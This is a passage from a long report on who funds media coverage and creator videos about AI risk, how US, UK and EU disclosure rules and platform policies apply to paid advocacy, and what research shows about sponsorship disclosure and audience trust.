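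Vox's Future Perfect, a section on global problems with roots in effective altruism, also depends partly on donors. The Rockefeller Foundation supported its launch in 2018. Future Perfect has disclosed in articles about AI that another supporter, the BEMC Foundation, belongs to James McClave, an early investor in Anthropic, and that Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI. It also states that its reporting is editorially independent. Most outlets disclose less about their financial links to AI companies.

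Some critics think journalists have been too slow to report on these donors. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticises coverage for rarely mentioning Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn or FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, although their money had built up hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. Such coverage is now less rare. In 2023, Politico reported on Moskovitz's funding of Senate staff, and Tani's article and the Washington Examiner's both reported on Tarbell's funding.

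### Money from AI companies

OpenAI has also funded newsrooms. In 2023 it gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and renewed that commitment in 2026. In 2024 it joined Microsoft in funding a $10 million programme run by the Lenfest Institute, half in grants and half in software credits. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), participating newsrooms include The Philadelphia Inquirer, Newsday and The Seattle Times, and each gets $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years.

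Unlike Tarbell's fellows, these fellows build tools and look for ways to keep local news in business. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) says The Seattle Times planned to use AI to help sell advertising. The programme therefore influences stories about AI less directly than paying a reporter's salary would. But a newspaper that relies on the tools may find it awkward to criticise the company that supplies them.

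Many publishers also license their articles to AI companies. Axios explains its agreement with OpenAI at the end of *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI can use part of the Axios archive, and in return it helps pay for new local editions and provides AI tools. Axios says it has editorial independence, but readers have to take this on trust, as they do with Tarbell's firewall.

In its report on creators, The Washington Post discloses its OpenAI partnership in a single bracketed sentence that gives no terms. The sentence follows a passage in which an OpenAI executive blames "doomers" for an attack on Sam Altman's home, so readers at least see it where it matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the report with that disclosure but did not mention its own funding due from OpenAI and Microsoft through the Lenfest programme.

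Publishers without a deal may have a stake too. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI over copyright. A newspaper suing OpenAI could gain from stories that make the company look reckless.

### Has the money changed the coverage?

None of these content analyses can settle that question, because none separates the work of Tarbell fellows from that of their colleagues or compares publishers before and after a deal with OpenAI. A good study would have to do both, and would also have to allow for newsrooms that asked for a fellow because they already wanted to write more about AI. Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI* reports that in October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi, Anita Gohdes and three co-authors called for independent research into the commercial and political interests behind stories about generative AI.

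The closest evidence is about whom journalists use as sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year before mid-2022. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its own developers or sellers. Companies can get this more positive coverage by answering reporters' calls, without paying anyone.

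Only a small share of stories were about existential risk, so any push by philanthropic donors to get extinction into the news cannot have had much effect by 2024.

### The AI Doc and The Last Invention

Films and podcasts have more time than a news story to explain the disagreement about AI risk. The podcast The Last Invention (2025), which the journalists Andy Mills and Gregory Warner made for Mills's company Longview, includes people who want to speed AI up as well as people who want to stop it.

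The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) has a similar range. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell and appears in it as an expectant father trying to understand what AI will do to the world. He interviews Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but also Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jeffrey Ladish. Producer Ted Tremper told Newsday that the film assumes "zero knowledge of the subject matter", and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it.

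Focus Features released the film in the United States and Universal distributed it abroad. Screen Daily names three production companies, Playgrounds, Cottage M and Fishbowl Films, but not the people who financed the film. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring of 2026, though trailer views are a poor measure of how many people watched the film.

Most critics liked the documentary *The AI Doc*. Apple TV's page for the film, *The AI Doc* (2026), shows 49 favourable reviews out of 57, and Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called it "engaging, if alarming". Critics who disliked it objected to its attempt at balance. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) called it an "Unproductive Both-Sides Documentary" in its headline, and Screen Daily's critic thought that in trying to be fair it ended up with no real perspective.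 Critics of AI-risk videos on YouTube usually complain instead that the videos are one-sided.

Viewers of the film can join an accompanying campaign on Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page by signing up to support principles such as international limits on AI and a public say in how companies develop it. The Center for AI Safety is an ally in the campaign. The campaign gives both groups a way to reach the film's audience, much as ControlAI's link did under the SciShow episode, but that does not mean either group paid for the film.

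Fundraising for another documentary, Making God, has been more open. The filmmakers asked for money on Manifund and told potential backers that, at most, the film might move viewers to protest or contact their legislators, as Blackfish and An Inconvenient Truth had done for other causes.

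## What must a paid creator disclose, and what should one disclose?

In the United States, a creator paid to recommend a chatbot has to tell viewers about the payment, but one paid to warn that AI could kill everyone, or to argue that Congress should leave AI companies alone, usually does not. American law treats commercial and political speech differently, and most paid advocacy about AI is political.

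### Paid praise for a product

The main US rules on paid recommendations are in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The guides explain how the FTC applies the legal ban on deceptive advertising, but are not themselves law. They focus on "material connections", which are ties between a creator and a seller that could affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation. These include money, free products, family relationships and the chance to appear on television. The creator must disclose such a connection if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it.

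The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. In answers to common questions, staff at the Federal Trade Commission suggest wording such as "This is an ad for" followed by the brand. Creators don't have to state how much they were paid. A note in the description under a YouTube video is not enough on its own, because many people never read it. Thanking a company is not enough either, since viewers may think the creator likes its product. The word "ad" at the start of a post usually works, but the staff advise that the creator should probably name the sponsor if viewers can't tell who it is and would care.

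Creators who already liked the product have to disclose too. Under the guides, a message counts as an endorsement even if the creator's views are identical to the sponsor's. The staff discuss a YouTuber who loves knives, receives free ones from manufacturers and is sure they don't affect his reviews. They advise him to mention the gifts anyway, because his viewers might judge the reviews differently if they knew. Sponsors may supply the exact words of a post, provided the creator honestly holds the opinion in it.

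If ControlAI had been selling something, its cartoon with Rational Animations might not have met this standard. The narrator thanked ControlAI only at the end, and the guides treat a disclosure in a television show's closing credits as too easy to miss.

### Paid arguments about policy

The guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so paid praise for American AI might count as an endorsement even if the creator names no app. But the material connection has to be with the seller of the product, and a nonprofit that warns about extinction has nothing to sell. The FTC staff also state that the agency has no jurisdiction over political advertisements, but they do not explain where promotion of an industry ends and politics begins. Build American AI's campaign went from one to the other at some point, as it moved from praising American AI in lifestyle posts to warning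 about China. The same difficulty arises outside AI. The Los Angeles Times (2025) described conservative influencers who took money to oppose restrictions on soda, with little disclosure, although they would have needed a label if a soda company had paid them to recommend the drink.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates money in federal elections, has separate rules for political advertisements. Under its *Technological Modernization* (2024), a campaign's video must carry a notice of who paid if the campaign posts it and pays the platform to show it to more people, but not if the campaign pays a creator to share it. The FEC reasoned that creators decide what to share with their own followers, who have chosen to hear from them. It overlooked that campaigns pay creators because followers trust a creator more than an advertisement.

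In *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard*, two FEC commissioners objected that the public might not realise it was watching paid political messages. In October 2025 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election rules, asked the FEC to change its rules. Its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* traces the exemption to 2006, when the FEC decided that bloggers need not disclose payments because campaigns already reported them. Campaigns now usually pay agencies, so the reports rarely name the creators. During the 2024 election, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying Village Marketing Agency almost $4 million, but the public cannot tell which posts the money bought.

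Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chair, defended the exemption in The Nightly's *The new dark money*. He said political speech has more constitutional protection than commercial speech, and that regulating influencers would be impractical and could lead the agency to micromanage campaigns. The stronger protection makes sense because a government with power over political argument could use it against its critics. But that risk is a better argument against restricting what creators can say than against requiring a label, which political ads on television already carry.

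Even if the FEC closed this gap, most paid videos about AI risk would still need no label, because they don't support or oppose a candidate. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June 2026 wouldn't require labels on most of them either. It covers people paid by a candidate or political committee, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Build American AI is a nonprofit, so the bill apparently wouldn't cover its payments.

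The investigation found four states with disclosure rules for paid political posts, all limited to state and local races. Political Wire's *Newsom Signs Influencer Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that California is tightening its rules by giving regulators the power to fine creators up to $5,000 per violation. A Californian could face that fine for failing to disclose a payment from a candidate for governor, but not for failing to disclose payment for a video about superintelligence.

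### Britain and the European Union

British and EU consumer law both prohibit hidden advertising for products. For paid messages about ideas, the British rules depend partly on who controls the content. The UK's advertising code requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable, and its regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority, generally treats a creator's post as an advertisement if the sponsor both paid for it and had some control over it. A video that ControlAI paid for and approved could therefore need a label, while a grant to a channel that kept full control would not create that duty. The authority can publicise violations but cannot fine creators. The code exempts advertising that mainly aims to influence voters in an election or referendum, but the Elections Act 2022 requires paid online election material to name its promoter.

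The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes closest to covering campaigns about AI. It has applied in full since October 2025 and covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. Each advertisement must carry a label naming the sponsor and a notice with details such as the amount spent. Political opinions expressed in a personal capacity are exempt, but payment for a message can bring it under the rules. A sponsored video urging Europeans to demand a ban on superintelligence would probably count, but one that only explained why some researchers fear extinction might not.

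Labels also depend on creators knowing who is paying them. heise online's *Study* describes Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which, according to experts, more than 100 influencers were unwittingly paid to post vague political messages. Romania cancelled the election amid the scandal. So that creators can name the real client, the EU regulation also requires sponsors and agencies to pass this information along.

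### What the platforms require

YouTube requires more of creators than US law does. *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements* defines a sponsorship as content that a third party, which may be promoting a message instead of a product, has financed in whole or in part. ControlAI's deals fit that definition. According to *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*, the creator of such a video must select a "paid promotion" button. This puts a label at the beginning of the video, but the standard label does not name the payer.

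It is less clear whether the rule covers grants. A foundation that supports a channel is financing its videos "in part", but YouTube's explanation for viewers, *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements*, describes sponsorships as videos financed by a company. A creator with a grant from a charity could reasonably think that the rule doesn't apply to them. YouTube plans to label deals that creators fail to disclose, according to PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*. Those deals will probably be easier to label when a video shows a product than when it makes an argument.

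TikTok bans paid political content, which gives creators a reason to hide that they were paid. Sander Jennings, an influencer, received $22,000 from Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California. He told reporters, in an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he and the campaign had agreed to disclose this in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. In seven of the posts for Porter that the reporters checked, the disclosure appeared only in a hidden section for comments flagged as potentially offensive. Other platforms have a similar problem. CADE's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging* says some creators avoid the official labels because these can trigger automatic enforcement of political advertising rules. In response to the EU regulation, Google, which owns YouTube, announced that it would stop accepting political advertising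 in the EU, including paid political promotions on YouTube. A creator there who correctly labelled a video as political advertising would therefore be admitting to breaking YouTube's rules.

NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting in which 35% of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates in the midterm elections without disclosing the payment. The sting tested how they would respond to an offer, so it doesn't show how often such deals take place.

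### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four kinds of payment. In the third, Build American AI paid for a post by the lifestyle creator Melissa Strahle, who labelled it an ad but did not name the organization.

| Case | What the law requires | What the platform requires | What the audience still does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid recommendation of a chatbot | A clear disclosure of the payment in the US, UK and EU | A paid promotion label on YouTube and a commercial content label on TikTok | The fee, and whether the sponsor asked for changes |
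| A nonprofit's sponsored video about AI extinction | US: usually nothing. UK: possibly a label, if the sponsor had control. EU: a label naming the sponsor, if the video aims to influence legislation | A paid promotion label on YouTube. TikTok bans the video if it counts as political | Who funds the nonprofit, and who wrote the script |
| Strahle's post for Build American AI | US: probably nothing if it is political. If it is an endorsement of an industry, "ad" may be enough, though FTC staff would probably want the sponsor named | A label if it is commercial. TikTok bans it if it is political | That Build American AI paid, what the group wants and who funds it |
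| An unrestricted grant to a channel | Usually nothing, unless the grant is connected to a product or, in the EU, to a particular political message | Unclear on YouTube, whose definition of sponsorship could include it | That the grant exists, and which subjects the channel would have chosen without it |

A viewer could learn more from the sponsored video than from Strahle's post, even though the post had a label and the video might legally have none. This is because a creator who thanks ControlAI gives viewers a name to look up.

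### Is disclosure enough?

Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole*, argues that "with a disclosure, an endorsement is just an ad". On this view, people can judge an argument for themselves once they know that someone paid for it. Creators can earn a living, and no regulator or platform has to decide which causes deserve support. Shaka Smith, an influencer described in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (Austin, 2026), came close to this ideal. He began a video supporting Tom Steyer for governor by telling viewers it was an ad, and his caption named Steyer's campaign as the payer. He then gave his reasons, including that AI should not replace artists.

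Many people object to such payments even when creators disclose them. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) cites a July 2026 survey in which 48% of respondents said that campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even with disclosure, while 18% said they should be and 17% would allow it for some types of content. The question was about candidates, so people may be more tolerant of payments for videos about science or policy.

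A creator who already believed the message might worry that a label makes a sincere opinion look bought. Michael Mezzatesta, who posts about the climate, told The Washington Post that he sometimes discloses political payments and sometimes doesn't, as the Campaign Legal Center notes in its petition. He decides based on how likely he would have been to make the post without any incentive. The FTC staff's answer to the knife reviewer applies here, because viewers can't see what a creator would have said unpaid. The creator can tell them about the payment and point to older, unpaid videos that make the same case. Disclosure also protects people who speak for free. Linzer and colleagues observe that commenters now regularly accuse unpaid creators of taking money.

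The timing of disclosure also matters. Dominick McGee, a right-wing influencer, posted an attack on Barack Obama hours before the House voted on a tax bill, and the post drew 1.3 million views. The Miami Herald reports that he revealed months later that he had been paid for it, on a website that listed the post among his "successful ad examples" and gave his prices. That was too late to help people judge the post before the vote.

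### When the sponsor fixes the script

Disclosure may not be enough when the sponsor decides what the creator concludes. The Federal Trade Commission accepts this for some products, and its guides give the example of a website that ranks headphones higher when their manufacturers pay. Telling readers about the payments would not fix the problem, because the rankings would still be false. If Huxiu was right that the offer Sabine Hossenfelder refused came with a finished script, disclosing the payment would not have solved the problem for her followers either.

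A creator who agrees with every line of the script is not lying, but viewers also expect a science communicator to have checked the claims and left out the weak ones. Someone who already accepts the conclusion is less likely to notice a bad argument for it. A fixed script would also prevent the creator from adding a caveat after reading a new paper, and a "paid" label would not reveal that restriction.

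It can be fine for a sponsor to supply text, because someone who has studied AI for years may well explain it more accurately than a presenter who covers a different science every week. ControlAI's help with the Rational Animations script was not wrong in itself. But the creator should be free to change or reject any of the text, and should tell viewers who helped write it. Medical journals similarly ask authors to state who funded a study and what part the funder played in designing it and writing it up.

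### Refusing the money

A creator could avoid these problems by refusing all money from advocacy groups. Suzanne Lambert, a progressive influencer and comedian with more than 1.3 million followers, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article that she has "never taken a cent" for an endorsement. But refusing advocacy money doesn't necessarily make a channel independent. If science channels turned down ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute but accepted sponsorship from chatbot companies, all their AI money would come from companies with products to sell. Creators who believed AI might kill everyone would also have less time to make videos about it, unless they could afford to work unpaid.

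This is a good argument for taking some advocacy money, but not for accepting every condition attached to it. Creators also have income from sources such as viewer payments and a share of advertising revenue. Channels that can live on that income can refuse both kinds of sponsor.

Believers may also overestimate how independent their beliefs are. Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, told the same reporters that he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. Steyer's campaign paid him $21,500. Greene said he had been critical of Steyer at first but came to see him as the most viable candidate. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but neither he nor his followers can be sure that the money had no influence. Rational Animations has a stronger case that it already believed its message, because it had made earlier cartoons on AI risk.

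### What professional codes ask

Journalists' codes are stricter than the law. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, tells its members to refuse fees that may compromise their integrity or impartiality, and to label sponsored content prominently. Britain's National Union of Journalists tells its members not to endorse commercial products in advertisements, apart from their own work or their employer's. Neither rule makes an exception for journalists who already hold the view they are paid to promote, so a reporter who already feared AI still could not take ControlAI's money to write a news story about it. Newsrooms accept grants, as those hosting Tarbell fellows have done, but they rely on editors to prevent donors from influencing the story.

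Independent science communicators have no professional body with comparable authority, and many have no editor to keep a sponsor from influencing their work. Political creators have started to write their own rules. In July 2026 Rynn Reed, the founder of Creator Congress, an organising hub for influencers, warned of "a race to the bottom" without standards and introduced a code that would require the hub's members to disclose payments even when the law does not.

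The journalists' ban on fees would suit presenters like Hossenfelder, whom Matt von Hippel calls truth-seekers. But if it applied to every educational channel, it would rule out the kind of funding that pays for *Sesame Street*. A more practical standard for those channels would be to name the payer at the start of the video and say whether the payer could change the script. If a grant funds a whole channel, the creator would need to do this in every video on the funder's subject, because many viewers will see only one.

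## Does learning who paid reduce trust?

Experiments on advertising and on science funding suggest that creators who name their sponsor at the start of a video will lose only a little trust on average. The loss looks much bigger when people learn about the payment afterwards. If they never learn about it, the speaker loses no trust, and viewers have no reason to be wary of the message.

### Why knowing about the money should matter

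In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. They called this persuasion knowledge. Someone shopping for a used car may recognise "another buyer is coming at four" as a sales tactic and discount it. In their model, people use such knowledge to judge both the product and the person selling it.

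A paid post gets around this defence until viewers realise that someone paid for it. They then interpret the same words differently, and may feel deceived or pressured and resist.

People who think about a persuader's motives won't necessarily resist the message, because they may decide the motives are decent. To judge the motives, they also need some idea of what they are. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. Most viewers know that a shoe company wants to sell shoes, but far fewer could say what ControlAI or Build American AI wants, so the name alone may not put them on guard.

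### When the audience knows from the start

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which pools the results of 57 data sets from 61 papers. The studies covered blogs, television programmes, games and newspaper articles, and the sponsor was nearly always a brand. Each result compares people who saw a disclosure with people who did not.

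| What the researchers measured | Average correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it was meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.13 |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero |

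A correlation of 0 would mean that disclosure made no difference, and 1 or −1 would mean that it fully determined people's answers. The correlation for credibility is small. If one person who saw a disclosure and one who didn't were picked at random, the first would give the lower credibility rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Disclosure did more to inform people than to put them off, and it barely changed what they intended to do.

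The negative correlation between disclosure and credibility was much stronger in American samples (−0.23) than elsewhere (−0.03), which matters for creators whose viewers are mostly American. When the disclosure used the word "advertising", credibility did not fall on average, though only six results tested this. Perhaps people give some credit for plain speaking. Either way, a creator has little reason to think that a vague label protects trust better than a clear one.

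Eisend and colleagues also tried to explain how disclosure affects people. Merely recognising something as an advertisement made people remember the brand better but did not lower their opinion of it. Their opinion fell when they understood that the content was meant to persuade them. A label that says only "ad" may therefore leave out what the sponsor wants viewers to think, which they would use to judge a message about AI policy.

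People also care who the payer is. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 American adults about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. They randomly varied the study's partners, using every combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy nonprofit. Participants rated how fair the research would be, for example whether the partners would hide findings they disliked.

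Including Kellogg's as a partner lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, and including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, the changes were −0.73 and +0.27. The university and the government agency made no clear difference to fairness in either experiment. Respectable partners could not fully make up for the company. In the trans fats experiment, the eight combinations that included Kellogg's had the eight lowest fairness ratings.

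A third experiment asked people to explain their answers. Of those who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% of the others. One participant said that a food company's involvement made them think of "the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

If this pattern holds for AI, naming a chatbot company as the sponsor would reduce trust in a creator more than naming a safety group, which might even increase it. But Besley and colleagues chose organisations that students had viewed fairly favourably in a pre-test, and a nonprofit that viewers dislike or have never heard of may get no such benefit. Build American AI is also a nonprofit, though technology investors back it. A viewer who saw only its name could give it the extra trust that people give to a charity, even though a reaction like the one to Kellogg's would be more appropriate.

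### When nobody notices the label

Besley and colleagues kept only participants who could correctly identify the partners, so they measured the effect of knowing who the partners were rather than the effect of printing a label. Outside an experiment, most people may never take in the label.

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested this with native advertising, paid material in the style of the articles around it. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, they showed 242 people a news page with a paid article that carried a disclosure label. Only 17 (7%) identified the article as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used phrases like "brand voice" or "presented by".

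In a second experiment, the researchers tracked where people looked. They found that 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 60% at one at the bottom and 90% at one in the middle. Yet only 17% of participants recognised the article as an advertisement, so many must have looked at a label without drawing that conclusion. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and also found that few people notice disclosures, but that those who do become alert to the attempt to persuade.

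These results partly explain why disclosure has such a small average effect on trust. If nine readers in ten miss a label, even a strong reaction from the tenth barely changes the average. So a creator who complies with every rule and loses no trust may have viewers who did not notice the label.

Unnoticed sponsorship does the speaker no harm, but it can still change what the audience believes. In an experiment on climate change astroturfing that Charles Cho and colleagues published in 2011, participants used websites that looked like the work of citizens' groups. Some copied content from genuine grassroots organisations and others from front groups set up to serve corporate interests. Participants who used the front groups' sites became less certain about what causes global warming and about humanity's part in it. This is the closest evidence on campaigns that pay ordinary people to post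 about AI, though not very close. Because the two kinds of site differed in content, the experiment shows that the front groups' material worked, but not how much of its effect came from looking like a grassroots movement.

Recognising an advertisement doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In a 2025 study by Michelle Amazeen and colleagues, people saw a real ExxonMobil advertisement in the form of a news article. According to Boston University, where Amazeen works, disclosures helped participants recognise the advertising, while "inoculation", a warning about misleading tactics, reduced their susceptibility to it. Amazeen told the University of Cambridge that the disclosures "didn't help them recognise that the material was biased and misleading". Viewers of a paid video about AI may likewise learn from a label that ControlAI or an industry group paid for it, but not know what it left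 out unless they know something about the subject.

### When people find out later

In Eisend and colleagues' analysis, the timing of the disclosure made the largest difference to credibility. The average correlation between disclosure and credibility was −0.42 when the disclosure came after the content, and −0.01 when it came at other times. If one randomly chosen person saw a late disclosure and another saw none, the first would give the lower credibility rating roughly three times in four.

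People who learn about the payment after accepting a recommendation as sincere have to revise their view of both the message and the person who gave it. They may also ask why no one told them earlier. That would explain the result, but the evidence for the result is weaker than its size suggests. Only 15 of the 82 credibility results involved late disclosure. Eisend and colleagues also looked at each factor separately, so the studies with late disclosure may have differed in other ways.

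"Late" here means after people had finished reading or watching, which matches a closing credit such as ControlAI's in the Rational Animations cartoon. A creator who discloses a sponsor this way has been honest but may still lose more trust than if the disclosure had come earlier. The match with an exposé is weaker. When journalists reveal a payment months later, they also accuse the creator of concealment, which could make the reaction worse. But many followers will never see the story, and others will have forgotten the post. Nobody has published before-and-after surveys of the followers of creators whom WIRED or Model Republic linked to hidden campaigns, so how much trust those creators lost is unknown.

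Audiences can also react badly to discoveries unrelated to money. Around the start of August 2026, viewers of Hank Green's series *Ask Hank Anything* noticed him saying "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase that chatbots often use. Some concluded that he was reading an AI-written script. Green answered that he had improvised the line while talking to a guest, but admitted leaning heavily on ChatGPT for research. *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his long apology, in which he wrote that "what I am most scared of is ruining myself for people". Green paused his personal channel and two daily puzzles.

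The fans were apparently wrong about the line, but AI did have a bigger part in the videos than they knew, as they suspected. Once they were looking for signs of AI, an ordinary phrase was enough to make them suspicious. Green seemed to understand what they thought they had lost, because he promised to guarantee that "my words are mine". A sponsor who writes part of a script also threatens that guarantee. Joe Hanson, who hosts the PBS science series *Be Smart*, says in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* (Randolph, 2026) that a trusted relationship with the audience "is our currency".

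The reaction was loud, but the people who complain online are not a representative sample of Green's roughly 32 million subscribers, and nobody measured subscribers' trust before and after. The episode also can't show whether viewers mind hidden use of AI more than hidden sponsorship, because Green had not hidden the SciShow deal with ControlAI.

### Does the damage spread?

Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many other creators and the companies that work with them reconsidered their use of AI after Green's apology. They evidently thought the same thing could happen to them, but there is little evidence on whether their audiences had become more suspicious.

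A paid message can harm the outlet that carries it. Amazeen and Muddiman found in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust* that native advertising made people view news publishers less favorably and as less credible. Attitudes to online publishers fell further than attitudes to long-established ones, perhaps because a reputation built over decades offers some protection. By analogy, SciShow might survive an unpopular sponsorship better than a small, new channel. The analogy could fail, though, because followers sometimes think of a creator as a friend, which is less common among a newspaper's readers.

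Researchers have looked less at whether distrust of one communicator spreads to others. In the climate experiment described below, one scientist's advocacy did not noticeably harm the standing of scientists in general, but he had not been paid. The comments accusing unpaid political influencers of taking money seem to show distrust spreading, but they come from the most suspicious viewers and don't show what the rest think.

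Damage to a cause is harder still to detect, and none of the studies above measured it. Someone who learns that a creator hid a payment might stop trusting the creator but keep worrying about AI for other reasons, or might decide that the whole subject is a paid campaign. Opponents of the safety groups encourage the second reaction when they describe warnings about AI as bought, and the groups encourage similar suspicion of the industry.

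### Do scientists lose trust by taking sides?

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they expect the public to stop seeing them as honest sources. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear in 2014 with a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In one, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he urged action in general or recommended a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal plants.

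Wilson's credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, and then "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. He was as credible when he campaigned against coal emissions as when he just described the evidence. The researchers suspected that people reacted more to what he advocated than to the fact that he advocated at all.

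One of the researchers described the limits of this finding in The Conversation article *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The posts were not partisan, participants saw all of them as more scientific than political, and a single post is easy to ignore. Wilson was also an older white man, as many people expect a scientist to be, and a woman or a scientist of another race might have had less freedom to advocate. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated.

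*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to four topics with 2,453 American adults. In the corrected figures (*Correction*, Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), recommending a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility when the topic was flu (an effect of −0.38), raised it when the topic was severe weather (0.26), and had practically no effect when it was climate change. Credibility also depended a lot on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

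A researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone, and says what governments should do about it, may therefore keep more of the public's trust than cautious colleagues expect. This finding should not be extended to paid creators. Nobody was paying Dr Wilson, so participants had little reason to doubt that he wanted to serve the public, and a fee would give them one. A call to ban superintelligence might also reduce trust, as Dr Wilson's call for nuclear plants did and his call for coal limits did not.

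### How disclosure can backfire

Besley and colleagues mention in passing that disclosure policies can make experts' advice worse. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested an estimate to them. Some advisers earned more if the participant guessed accurately, and others if the participant guessed high.

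In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers who stood to gain from high guesses exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict of interest. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than without disclosure. The researchers suggested that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Advisers may also have raised their figures because they expected people to mark them down.

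Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was biased, or denied the adviser a payment that both of them now knew about. People felt less pressure when someone else made the disclosure or when they could choose in private.

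The second problem should be mild on YouTube, where a viewer can close the video without offending anyone. It could be stronger when a teacher or a neighbour posts a paid message to people who know them and will meet them again. The first problem seems more relevant to large channels. A presenter who has said "ControlAI sponsored this video" might feel less need to include a counterargument, because viewers know the video is sponsored. But a science presenter could lose their career if their exaggerations came to light, whereas the advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect. Both results strengthen the case for letting creators change the script, though neither is a good reason to conceal a payment.

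### Applying this to messages about AI risk

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same message about AI risk with and without the name of whoever paid for it. Estimates for AI therefore have to come from studies of brands, food research and climate change.

The findings on attention are probably the most applicable to sponsored videos about AI. Eisend and colleagues found no clear difference between online and offline media in how disclosure affects people, and a sponsored explainer resembles a channel's other videos at least as closely as a native advertisement resembles a news article. Viewers have no obvious reason to notice labels better when the subject is AI. Early disclosure also seems likely to keep its advantage over late disclosure, because feeling deceived does not depend on the product.

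The size of the loss is much less certain. In the advertising studies, disclosure reduced credibility considerably for products that people don't think hard about (−0.30) and hardly at all for products that they do (−0.04). This suggests a small loss if viewers take extinction seriously enough to think hard about it. But viewers can't test a forecast of extinction as they could a product, so they depend far more on the presenter, and a small loss of trust might weaken the message more than it would an advertisement.

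The effect of prior opinion is also unknown. People who already distrust technology companies may take an industry sponsor as proof of bad faith and overlook a safety group's money, and people who dislike "doomers" may do the reverse. Besley and colleagues' results for Kellogg's and the Union of Concerned Scientists are averages, so they don't show how either organization's critics responded.

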